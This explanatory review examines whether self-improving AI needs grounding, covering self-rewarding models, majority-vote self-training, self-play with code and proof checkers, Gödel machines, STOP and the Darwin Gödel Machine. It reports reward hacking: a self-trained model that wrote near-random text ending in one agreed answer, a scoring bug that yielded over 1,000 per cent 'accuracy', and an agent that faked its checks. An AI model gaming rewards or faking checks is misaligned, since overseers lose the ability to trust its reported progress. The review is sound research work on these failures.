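# Self-improving AI after grounding: whether systems that learn from the results of their actions could accelerate their own progress

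## The claim that AI must be grounded before it can improve itself

Self-improving AI is artificial intelligence that improves its own performance by making lasting changes to itself. It may change its program code, its written instructions or the numbers inside its neural network. The idea was mostly a thought experiment for decades, but there are now survey papers about it and venture-funded companies working on it.

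Some writers hold that AI systems can do little to improve themselves as long as they only process text. They think an AI must first be "grounded", meaning that it must act, observe what happens and change in response, and that its progress could speed up after that. This view combines several claims, and whether they are true depends heavily on what counts as grounding and improvement.

### How current systems learn

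A language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting what comes next. The network consists of layers of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. An algorithm sets the weights during training. When the network's output misses the target, the algorithm adjusts them slightly so that the next attempt comes closer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, they refine the result for particular uses, which takes less computing and a lot of human work.

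The most relevant post-training method here is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task and receives a score, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from people, who choose between two answers, or from an automated check, such as whether a program runs correctly. Much of the dispute over grounding is about where the score should come from.

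A model's weights usually stay fixed after training, but the system around them can still change. An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop, repeatedly observing the state of a task and acting on it. The harness is everything around the model that shapes its work. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) lists its contents as tools, memory, stored skills, the information that goes into each call to the model, and the code that coordinates all this. An agent can get better at its job by editing its own harness, without any change to the weights.

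To test whether a system has improved, researchers use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks can easily mislead, because a model can score well without being more capable if the questions leaked into its training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this among the reasons why AI systems often do better in tests than in real use. A convincing claim that a system has improved itself therefore needs a held-out test, made up of tasks it was not exposed to while it was improving.

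### From meaning to correction

The word "grounding" comes from a puzzle about meaning. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, which defines each unknown string of characters using other unknown strings. A person who already speaks another language might just manage it, as cryptologists decipher ancient scripts, by drawing on that language and their experience of the world. Someone learning Chinese as a first language would go from symbol to symbol without ever reaching a meaning. Harnad thinks that a program which manipulates symbols purely by their shape has the same problem, and that any meaning in its output comes from the people who read it.

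Harnad's proposed solution is to connect words to the senses. To tell horses from mules, a mind keeps analog copies of what the eye receives and learns to detect the features that distinguish horses. "Horse" is then the name for whatever the mind detects this way, and new words can be defined by descriptions that combine such names.

In the debate about self-improvement, grounding has a more practical meaning. It means tying what a system represents to the world by letting it act, observe the results and change when the results are bad. For example, an agent repairing a program reads a failing test, forms an account of the bug and edits a line, predicting that the test will now pass. It runs the test, sees it fail again and revises its account, which completes one loop of perception, action, observed consequence and update.

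A system can be grounded in Harnad's sense without being grounded in this one, and vice versa. The repair agent has no senses, so nothing ties its words to things in the way Harnad wanted, but the test still corrects it. A model trained on a billion photographs may have something like Harnad's feature detectors, but it has never done anything that could go wrong. Correction is what matters for self-improvement, because a system that changes itself has to find out which changes to keep, and it can do that whether or not it "understands" them.

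### Foster-McBride's essay

In *From Knowledge to Wisdom in AI*, an October 2025 essay, the consultant Christopher Foster-McBride makes the claim in a fairly pure form. He starts from Aristotle's practical wisdom, the ability to judge well in particular situations, which a person gains only through experience. Today's models, he argues, have enormous knowledge but have never borne the consequences of an action. He treats grounding and scale as complementary, with large-scale training giving an agent a broad starting point that acting in the world then calibrates.

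Foster-McBride briefly discusses two examples of self-improvement, which he calls self-optimisation. Self-rewarding language models grade their own answers and then train on the grades. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own code, tests the new versions and keeps the better ones. Foster-McBride grants that both matter, but writes that they "refine symbolic behaviour within a symbolic space". He expects self-optimisation to speed up a system's improvement once the system acts and bears the consequences, much as practice and reflection reinforce each other in people. He thinks reflection without action tends towards overconfidence.

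He allows for several kinds of grounding:

- Digital grounding comes from actions in software whose effects something outside the model can verify, such as running code or executing a payment.
- Physical grounding comes from a body's actions, with all the friction, sensor noise and risk of damage that a body brings.
- Social grounding comes from dialogue, norms and shared tasks, including the ratings and replies that an assistant receives from millions of users.

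This list conflicts with Foster-McBride's own account of grounding. He calls digital grounding genuine, and his example is an environment in which a model writes code and tests it. The Darwin Gödel Machine does that, so by his standard it is already grounded, at least digitally, and can't be an example of symbols shuffling symbols. The self-rewarding model fits that description much better, since it is the only judge of its own answers. The strong reading of his claim, that nothing counts as grounded until AI has a body, therefore contradicts the essay's own definitions. The claim that something outside the model has to judge the changes is still consistent with them.

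The essay is an unreliable source of data. It credits the driverless-car company Waymo with more than 20 million miles on public roads, but cites a report with 7.2 million in its title. It cites a paper on four-legged walking to support its claim that a robot learned to handle objects in four to eight hours. Its many other figures, including predictions tied to specific dates, also need checking before they are used.

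Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has worked on self-improving systems for more than three decades, defends a version of the claim that requires AI to have a body, though his reason is manufacturing. He told Schlak (2026), for *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, that the real leap will begin when AI can navigate the physical world as well as a human, because robots that can operate human machines and tools could build more and better robots. In the same article, Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI, offers a version that doesn't require robots. In Yang's view, the gap is in verification, because if an AI cannot tell whether what it has made is any good, the self-improvement loop may stall after one round.

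### Silver and Sutton's version

The most influential statement of this claim by researchers is Silver and Sutton (2025), *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Richard Sutton is a Turing Award winner who helped found reinforcement learning, and David Silver, his former doctoral student, led work on it at Google DeepMind. They argue that AI has relied on human data, that the useful part of that data is running out, and that imitation alone probably cannot take a system beyond human ability in many important fields. They propose that agents learn from their own experience instead, because the new source of data has to improve as the agent does.

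Silver and Sutton's central distinction is between rewards based on human prejudgement and grounded rewards, which measure the consequences of an action. Suppose an assistant proposes a cake recipe. An expert who scores the recipe after reading it is prejudging it, while a person who bakes the cake, eats it and reports that it tasted good is supplying a grounded reward. Human feedback can therefore be grounded if it comes after the fact. Silver and Sutton argue that prejudgement usually limits performance, because an agent cannot discover a strategy that its rater fails to appreciate. Without grounding, they write, an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". Their example is an agent trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago, which might explain physical events by spirits and could not find out that it was wrong.

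The ceiling is real, but it may be higher than the essay suggests. It depends on what raters can recognise, and people can often recognise a better answer than they could have produced. The argument is strongest where nobody can judge an idea by looking at it, as with a new drug or material.

Silver and Sutton's best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with around a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system, and went on to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It did this without a body or contact with the physical world, which supports the view that outside correction is what matters. But it provides little evidence about whether experience will work as well in messier settings. Silver and Sutton note that earlier systems mastered board games and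 video games but did not progress from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones.

Their argument also doesn't require the learning method itself to improve. An agent could learn from experience for years using one algorithm that people wrote and never changed. Near the end, they suggest that the time it takes to gain physical experience may act as "a natural brake" on self-improvement. A new drug, for example, still has to go through trials, however clever its designer.

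### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea that AI could accelerate its own progress is much older, and it originally had nothing to do with grounding. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good expected the first such machine by 2000.

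In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) reconstructs the argument for an intelligence explosion premise by premise and argues that it depends mainly on the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more capable than the last, capability grows more than a hundredfold after fifty generations. Chalmers also describes a way the thesis could fail, in which the gains shrink from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on. Machines would still be improving machines, but capability would level off about 21 per cent above where it started.

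Chalmers adds that the process could begin with any system able to build a sufficiently better version of itself, even if that system isn't at human level. The capacity that amplifies itself could be as narrow as programming, but other abilities would then grow explosively only to the extent that they correlate with programming ability.

Good treats design as pure thought, and the grounding claim challenges that assumption. If designing a better machine requires experiments, each generation has to wait for their results, and the pace of improvement depends on how long the experiments take and how much they cost. A code test takes seconds, while a robot trial takes longer and can break the robot.

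### Improving, and improving at improving

"Recursive self-improvement" has become a loose phrase. Axios, in *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026), applies it to models that keep learning after release. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, offer the most careful definitions. Their subject is robots, but their scheme works for any agent. They divide a system into four parts: the model's weights Θ, the harness H, a store of experience D, and an improvement procedure Φ, which proposes changes, trains the model and decides what to keep. The model and harness do the work. The improvement procedure makes them better at it. One round of improvement looks like this, with a prime marking the new version of each part:

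(Θ′, H′, Φ′) = Φ(Θ, H, Φ; D′)

The procedure Φ takes the whole system, including Φ itself, and the latest experience, and returns the next version of the system. If the new version's procedure, Φ′, is the same as Φ, the system may be improving itself, but the way it improves hasn't changed.

Suppose a company has an agent that fixes software bugs. Its store of experience is a log of every attempted repair and the test results. Each night its improvement procedure reviews the day's failures, drafts a new instruction for the harness, tries it on some old bugs and keeps it if more of them get fixed. One night it adds "reproduce the bug before editing anything", and the agent goes from fixing 50 of 100 held-out bugs to fixing 60. This is self-improvement because the system made the change and kept it, and the gain shows up on tasks it had never seen.

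Suppose the procedure also edits itself, so that instead of drafting instructions from one failure at a time, it first groups failures by cause. We can test whether this is a recursive gain by running the old and new procedures on the original agent, with the same log and computing budget. If the old procedure again produces an agent that fixes 60 bugs and the new one produces an agent that fixes 65, the system has become better at improving itself. The comparison is necessary because a fixed procedure can also raise scores night after night, so rising scores alone don't show recursion.

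Zhou and colleagues require the gain to hold across tasks, and they want an evaluator that the system can neither read nor modify. Otherwise, a system that rewrites the test for which changes to keep could learn to pass it without improving. They also grade robots on a six-level scale and conclude that nobody has yet demonstrated recursive self-improvement in a robot.

Other definitions require less. In many systems, one agent both does the work and edits itself. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* counts such a system as recursive if it keeps its changes and uses the updated version to make more. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) asks whether a retained change alters how the next improvement is made. Neither definition requires the next improvement to be larger or take fewer resources. Zhou and colleagues' definition is more useful for studying acceleration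 because its matched comparison tests whether the improvement procedure has become better.

### Three claims in one

With these terms in place, the opening view separates into claims that different evidence could support or sink.

- Grounding is necessary for sustained self-improvement. This is the "only after grounding" in Foster-McBride's essay, and the echo chamber in Silver and Sutton's. A system that kept gaining on held-out tests, round after round, with nothing but its own judgement to guide it, would refute the claim. A gain that fades after a few rounds would fit it, though other causes could produce the same fade.

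- Grounding makes self-improvement more effective. This can be true even if ungrounded systems also improve. The test is a comparison: the same starting system and the same budget, with and without feedback from real outcomes. The cost of the feedback has to go into the budget, because a signal that is accurate but slow may lose to one that is rough and nearly free.

- Grounded self-improvement compounds into accelerating growth. Here a better agent is not enough. Each round has to make later rounds more productive, by enough to outrun the rising difficulty of the remaining problems. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) points out that in ordinary research, further progress takes more and more human effort. Acceleration that comes from extra staff or extra chips doesn't count as self-sustaining either, so the evidence has to hold human labour and computing power fixed,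 or at least measure how much they contributed.

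## Where a self-improving system gets its corrections

In most systems that train themselves, the model generates several answers, a judge scores them, and the model trains on the highest-scoring ones before the next round. Agents that rewrite their own code follow a similar loop, except that the judge scores changed versions of the agent. Generating and training are routine by now, but judging is harder to get right, and it matters more because training strengthens whatever the judge rewards.

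A self-improving system can get its corrections from the model itself, which grades its own answers or counts how often they agree with each other. Corrections can also come from a program that checks the answers, such as a test suite or a proof checker. Or the system can act on an answer and observe the result, such as whether a robot's grip holds or slips. If self-improvement needs grounding, a model that judges itself should stop improving fairly soon.

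### When the judge is wrong on 20 tasks out of 100

Suppose a model is right half the time on each of 100 tasks. Its judge prefers right answers on 80 of the tasks and wrong answers on the other 20. In each round, the model writes two answers per task and the judge picks one. Training then shifts the model until it gives right and wrong answers in the same proportions as the picks.

Let p be the chance that an answer is of the kind the judge prefers. The judge can pick such an answer if at least one of the two attempts produces it, so after one round p becomes 1 − (1 − p)². True accuracy is p on the 80 tasks and 1 − p on the 20, so overall accuracy is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p).

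| Rounds completed | Judge's score | True accuracy | True accuracy if a correct outside check picks instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 65% | 75% |
| 2 | 94% | 76% | 94% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 79.8% | 99.6% |

With more rounds, the judge's score approaches 100 per cent, but true accuracy approaches only 80. Nothing inside the loop would reveal this 20-point gap. An outside check that picks correctly on every task removes the 80 per cent limit.

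The self-judged model still gained 30 points without anyone giving it an answer, which is why people keep trying this approach. But on the 20 misjudged tasks, the share of right answers fell from 1 in 2 to 1 in 4, then 1 in 16, then 1 in 256. A perfect checker added after the third round would find almost no right answers to reward on those tasks. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) describes the same problem in real training, where the correct answer can disappear from a model's samples so early that no later verifier can recover it. A bonus for rare answers can help. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes another safeguard that detects when right answers are dropping out of the vote and intervenes, but the reward still comes from the model's own answers.

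### Models that grade their own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, built the self-grading system that Foster-McBride discusses. They first trained Llama 2 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade one. The resulting model wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded them out of five against a rubric. The team paired the best answer with the worst and trained the model to make the better one more likely. This produced a second model, and the team used its answers and grades to train a third in the same way.

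When GPT-4 compared their answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, the three models had win rates of 9.9, 15.4 and 20.4 per cent. The models also improved at grading answers, with their agreement with human rankings of pairs of answers rising from 78.7 to 81.7 per cent.

This was encouraging in 2024, but two rounds of training on self-assigned grades are weak evidence for open-ended self-improvement. The answers more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues note that longer answers are known to tend to get higher ratings. Scores on a benchmark of school maths problems fell slightly, from 60.3 to 57.7 per cent. The team also expected the gains to level off.

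A model can improve by grading itself only while it recognises good answers more reliably than it produces them. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. In the worked example, the model starts at 50 per cent and its judge is right on 80 per cent of tasks, so the model can gain 30 points before the gap closes. The gap doesn't always exist at the start. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which models made their answers worse when they corrected themselves without outside evidence.

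Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tried to exploit the gap with a majority vote. A maths model with 7 billion weights answered each problem 32 times, and every answer that matched the most common one earned a reward. On two of three training sets, this worked about as well as training on the true answers. On the third, which had about 17,000 competition problems, accuracy on held-out tests peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the majority-vote reward rose sharply. The model had started to write near-random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem, which earned full reward because its answers agreed. This is a clear case of specification gaming, in which a system scores well on a measure but fails at what the measure was meant to capture.

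He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain the collapse mathematically. Suppose the most common answer to a problem has probability p. If training fully optimises the reward for matching that answer, with a penalty for straying from the current model, the probability becomes

p′ = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

where k is greater than 1 and grows as the penalty gets weaker. With k = 3, an answer that starts at 40 per cent goes to 67, then 86, then 95 per cent. Real training goes only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction. Correctness appears nowhere in the formula, so the model becomes certain of whatever it answered most often at the start.

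He and colleagues then trained a small model with five kinds of self-judged reward and tuned the settings for each. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse, and a run that combined the most stable choices still collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer produced very short answers, and rewarding low uncertainty produced repetition. Training on 128 problems or fewer avoided the collapse, probably because it changed the model so little.

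The formula and the worked example treat each problem separately, but in a real network all problems share the same weights. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that when a model trains on a large batch of problems, a problem's own label accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on it, and the other problems in the batch account for the rest. Wrong votes therefore do little harm if they push the weights in unrelated directions, because they cancel out while the right votes add up. The average update still pointed in the right direction when Wilson and colleagues flipped 30 per cent of the true labels at random, but it pointed slightly away from it when they flipped about as many according to answer length.

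So training can get past the 80 per cent ceiling. The model's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of 134 hard held-out problems, and after 20 steps of majority-vote training it was right on 13 of those 66. The ceiling would apply again if the judge's mistakes had a common cause, such as a widespread misconception. Over the same 20 steps, training on true answers raised the accuracy of the majority answer on a maths benchmark from 74.7 to 84.5 per cent, while training on majority votes raised it only to 77.2 per cent. Because these runs were so short, they help explain the early rise in self-judged training but are much weaker evidence against a later fall.

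A model can also judge its own answers fairly well when they are easy enough to check. He et al. gave models a puzzle in which they had to combine given numbers to reach a target such as 24, and had the same models check the arithmetic. Accuracy kept rising, without the usual collapse. The paper classifies this as an external reward, which is a bit generous because the model does the checking. But whether an expression equals 24 doesn't depend on the model's preferences, and that seems to matter more than whether the checker is separate from the model.

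### Self-play without an outside check

Some systems have the model write its own problems too. In R-Zero, a challenger writes questions and a solver answers them, and the solver's majority vote serves as the answer key. The challenger gets the highest reward when the solver is about 50 per cent sure of its answer. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that R-Zero typically plateaus or gets worse after three rounds, and attributes this to questions that look varied but exercise the same few skills. A version with more varied questions kept improving for all five rounds of the experiment. Model size also matters. In *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains agents to use software tools through self-play, smaller models peaked around the third round, while a larger one was still improving after five.

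The result hardest to reconcile with the necessity claim comes from *J-Zero* (2026), which trains a judge alongside the challenger and the solver. It improved through all ten rounds, gaining 9.5 points on benchmarks with checkable answers and 11.2 points on those without. Some of the judge's training comparisons include answers better than the solver can produce in a single attempt, and removing these comparisons hurt performance more than removing the others. The sustained improvement doesn't fit the view that self-judged gains always fade within a few rounds, though ten rounds are too few to show whether the gains eventually plateau.

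### Training on unfiltered output

Model collapse, in the original sense of the term, can happen when each generation of a model trains on the previous generation's output. Rare cases drop out and distortions build up. This is a different problem from a bad judge, because it can happen with no judge at all.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue formally that such a closed loop has no tendency to improve. A successor that imitates the current model perfectly is a copy, while one that learns from a limited sample differs from it only by chance and loses variety on average. They measure variety as the probability that two random outputs differ. In their simplified model, a successor built from N samples keeps, on average, a fraction 1 − 1/N of its predecessor's variety. With 1,000 samples per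 round, about 37 per cent of the original variety is left after 1,000 rounds.

Zenil and colleagues then add outside data. If a fraction α of a round's training target comes from the real world, the remaining error is multiplied by 1 − α. They argue that α doesn't have to stay above a fixed minimum forever. Whether the error falls to zero depends on the total amount of correction over time, provided that the samples grow fast enough to keep random noise down. If the outside share falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 and so on, a tenth of the original error is left after nine rounds, and the error keeps falling towards zero. But if the share falls from 1/4 to 1/9 to 1/16 and so on, half of the original error never goes away.

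The main objection to the results on model collapse is that they depend on discarding the old data. Zenil and colleagues cite work in which keeping the real data alongside the synthetic data prevented collapse, and other work in which correcting the synthetic examples stabilised training. They conclude that these findings don't conflict, because they concern different ways of updating a model.

Zenil and colleagues' argument also covers less than their paper's title suggests. If a loop has a judge that selects among outputs, the successor is no longer a copy, so the result about copying doesn't apply. They accept this, and count proof checkers, software tests, measurements and failed experiments as outside correction, even if people wrote almost none of the training data. They distrust loops in which the same family of models supplies the proposals, the targets and the judgements. The score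 in such a loop can go up just because the model's answers become more consistent with each other, as happened in the majority-vote experiments.

### Self-play against a program that checks

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) checks answers by running Python code instead of taking a majority vote. A single model writes and solves the problems, each built from a program, an input and the resulting output.

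1. The model writes a program and an input for it.
2. Python runs the program. The system discards it if it crashes, uses forbidden packages or gives different outputs on two runs.
3. The system hides part of the problem. The model has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples.
4. Python checks the answer, and a correct one earns a reward of 1.
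5. The model also earns a reward for having written the problem, equal to 1 minus the solver's success rate. A problem that the solver gets right one time in four earns 0.75. If the solver always or never succeeds, the reward is 0.
6. Training updates the model on both rewards, and the loop starts again.

Zhao and colleagues began with a coding model of 7 billion weights and one program that returns its input unchanged. The model's average score on coding benchmarks rose from 56.6 to 61.6. Its average in maths rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the self-play contained only coding problems. Larger models gained more. Across both subjects, models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points.

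The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle refers only to this stage of training, since the starting model had already learned from large amounts of human text and code. Some models trained on human-written maths problems still did better in maths, with averages of up to 45.8. The starting model also makes a big difference. The main results come from Qwen, a Chinese family of models, and Wilson and colleagues point out that Qwen models improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3.2 points overall.

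A reliable checker also doesn't guarantee that the gains last. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) reports that a model trained on pass-or-fail grades for its code improved and then collapsed, and attributes the collapse to hidden damage that built up during training. Where the check is applied may also matter. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) compares the reward for solving problems with the gate that decides which problems enter training. Self-play with a strict gate stayed stable under every reward in the study, even one that only rewarded the model for agreeing with itself, but it collapsed under every reward when the gate was removed. Absolute Zero has a gate in step 2, so throwing out bad problems may have contributed as much to its stability as grading the answers did.

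Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran self-play for much longer and used Lean to check every proof. Lean is a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check each step. A model with 7 billion weights tried to prove 3,323 theorems, with eight attempts at each per round. For every theorem it had not yet proved, another copy of the model wrote an easier, related one for practice.

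With this set-up alone, the practice theorems degenerated. More than 80 per cent ended up with conclusions that strung alternatives together with "or", and they did little to help with the target theorems. Bailey and colleagues therefore added a third copy, the guide, which scored each practice theorem for relevance and clarity. After 200 rounds with the guide, the small model had proved more of the target theorems than a 671-billion-weight model from the same family did in four attempts at each.

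The guide is a model that judges another model's work, and its rubric came from people who read the generated problems and noted their flaws. Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether a theorem is worth practising on. The training therefore needed both self-judgement and outside checks, which people who make the necessity claim tend to treat as rivals.

### Mathematics as a test of the claim

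Mathematics is the easiest place to test whether AI needs physical experience to improve. AlphaProof reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad without any. It trained on millions of problems that software had translated into formal language, as He and colleagues note. AI can therefore get much better at competition mathematics without physical experience. This result doesn't settle whether a system can go beyond what people know in this way, because Olympiad problems already have known solutions.

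In the self-play experiment by Bailey and colleagues, such gains continued over 200 rounds. However, the main measure was progress on a fixed set of theorems, not performance on a held-out test.

A proof checker counts as grounding by Foster-McBride's definition of digital grounding, since something outside the model verifies the result and can reject it. Under that definition, mathematics is not a counterexample to the claim that grounding is necessary, but the claim now requires only a judge that the model's preferences can't shift. Most of the evidence on self-judged training supports this weaker claim, with J-Zero as the main exception. That claim gives no reason to wait for robots, because much of mathematics and software already has such a judge.

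One could instead deny that Lean provides grounding, because it only manipulates symbols by rules, like the programs Harnad had in mind. But then grounding isn't necessary for self-improvement, since AlphaProof, Absolute Zero and the Lean self-play system all improved without physical feedback. A defender might reply that these models absorbed human experience through their training data. That is true, but it is true of every language model, so it can't be what AI still lacks.

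It makes more sense to count the proof checker as a source of corrections, though a limited one. Lean checks only whether a proof establishes a formal statement, so someone has to get the statement right. Bailey and colleagues started with 5,000 problems that software had translated into Lean, and dropped about a third because another AI model judged that translation errors had made them impossible to prove.

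Most work has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, so only a real test can establish whether a drug works or a gripper will hold a wet glass. The results are noisy, but this may matter less than it seems. Wilson and colleagues show that flipping a fraction ε of labels at random leaves the direction of the expected update unchanged and multiplies its size by 1 − 2ε, so with 30 per cent of labels wrong, the expected update is still 40 per cent as large. A sensor that misreads at random could therefore provide better corrections than a model that makes fewer mistakes but always of the same kind. This extrapolates from maths problems to physical ones, and real sensors have systematic faults too.

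Open-ended science is harder still, because nobody has fixed the test in advance. As Zenil and colleagues point out, a system investigating an unfamiliar process may have to decide what to measure, which instruments to build and which experiments would distinguish between rival explanations. The system has to rely on its own judgement to choose experiments, even though their results come from nature.

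## Agents that rewrite their own code and instructions

An agent that edits its own harness, the code and instructions around its model, has to tell good edits from bad ones. The first rigorous proposal required the system to prove that an edit would help before making it.

### Proof before any change

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described in theory an agent that rewrites its own code. One part of the agent's initial program acts in the world, for example by controlling a robot, and the other searches for proofs. The program also contains axioms that describe the hardware, the program itself, the environment and a utility function, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

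The search produces pairs, each consisting of a possible rewrite and a proof. It succeeds when a proof establishes that

expected utility of making this rewrite now > expected utility of keeping the current code

The machine then makes the rewrite, which can replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

A Gödel machine rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite is better than keeping the current code. Keeping the current code includes the option of searching for a better rewrite, so the proof must also show that switching now beats waiting. The machine therefore doesn't automatically accept the first rewrite that helps a little. The proof also accounts for how the rewrite will affect every later one, so if the machine's axioms are right, it can't become better at its tasks while unknowingly ruining its ability to improve.

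It may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worthwhile, but proofs for other rewrites can be hard or impossible to find. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to skip some useful rewrites because it can't prove they are useful. It will miss others because their proofs take too long to find. Schmidhuber's search is optimal only up to a constant factor, which can be enormous. If proof-writing programs use 10 possible instructions, a particular 20-instruction program starts with a probability of 1 in 10²⁰, and the search can take around 10²⁰ times as long as that program would alone.

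For agents built on language models, even writing suitable axioms seems hopeless. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent, which sounds useful but may confuse an agent whose model learned to work with a different tool. They consider it impossible in practice to prove that such a change will help, so they test the changed agent instead.

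Testing is much easier, but it gives up most of what the proof provided. A good score is evidence only about the tested tasks, and it may be partly luck. A different edit might still be better, and an edit that raises the score now may make later edits worse.

### STOP, a program that improves programs

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system that relies on testing. Its central part is an "improver", a program I that takes a scoring function u, a solution s and a language model L, and returns a new solution s′ = I(u, s, L). The first improver prompts the model for several new versions of the solution and returns the one with the highest score.

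An improver is itself a piece of code, so it can work on itself. Zelikman and colleagues score an improver by the average quality of the solutions it produces on a set of training tasks. If û is that score, each round of self-improvement is

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

The experiment used GPT-4, and the task was a puzzle: find a hidden rule in noisy strings of bits. The average score on held-out puzzles rose over one to three rounds. GPT-4 had rewritten the improver to use search methods such as genetic algorithms, which combine and mutate promising solutions.

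One improved version of the improver, tested without further changes on five new kinds of task, beat the original on all of them. Its score rose from 21 to 75 per cent on a standard logic problem, but only from 20.6 to 22.1 on an assignment problem. This is real evidence of a better improver, because both versions faced the same tasks. It is weaker evidence of acceleration, because a program that is better at improving other code isn't necessarily better at improving itself.

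The model, the tasks and the scoring function stayed fixed, and the results depended heavily on the choice of model. With GPT-3.5, only 3 of 25 runs gained at least 3 per cent, and average performance fell. Average performance also fell with Mixtral, an open-weight model. An early version of the scoring function had a bug that let a program return its predictions in the wrong format and receive an "accuracy" of over 1,000 per cent.

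### The Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP keeps one improver at a time, so a bad edit can spoil everything that follows. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps a whole population of coding agents. It works as follows:

1. **Archive.** The run starts with one agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It has a command line and an editor that can only view or overwrite whole files.
2. **Choice of parent.** The system picks an agent from the archive at random, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring.
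3. **Diagnosis.** Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. It then proposes one general improvement.
4. **Self-edit.** The parent implements the proposal in a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
5. **Test.** The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, followed by more if it does well enough.
6. **Retention.** The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

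An agent with score α, between 0 and 1, and n working children has a chance of selection proportional to

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent that solves half its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 30 per cent but has no children gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of problems from real Python projects, and Polyglot covers several programming languages. The agents gave themselves finer editing tools, and learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. The team also ran versions of the system with parts removed:

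| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the biggest difference. Without it, the system gained only 3 points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot. The best SWE-bench agent descended from two agents that had scored worse than their parents, and a system that kept only its current best agent would have discarded them.

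Self-modification mattered less than the headline result suggests. When the unchanged starting agent made all the edits, the system still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. The 11-point difference may overstate the benefit of self-modification, because the full run cost about $22,000 and the fixed-editor run about $10,000, although both had the same number of rounds. Still, 51 per cent of the agents produced by the full system could edit code, compared with 33 per cent when the starting agent did the editing, which suggests that the editors improved.

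The gains held up only partly on new tasks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, most of which the system had not used for selection, the score rose 16.5 points, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent, compared with a rise of 24 points on the 50 tasks that guided the search. The best SWE-bench agent also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, double the starting agent's score, but the best Polyglot agent scored only 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench.

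Results with other models were just as uneven. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent's code raised the SWE-bench score from 19 to 59.5 per cent, but the Polyglot agent's code raised the Polyglot score only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent. Some edits evidently made up for the weaknesses of a particular model.

Zhang and colleagues held constant the model's weights, the benchmarks, and the rules for choosing which agents to modify and which new versions to keep. They leave open whether a longer run would keep producing improvements. The benchmark is also a weak point, and in a side experiment an agent faked its checks.

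### AlphaEvolve and the cost of training

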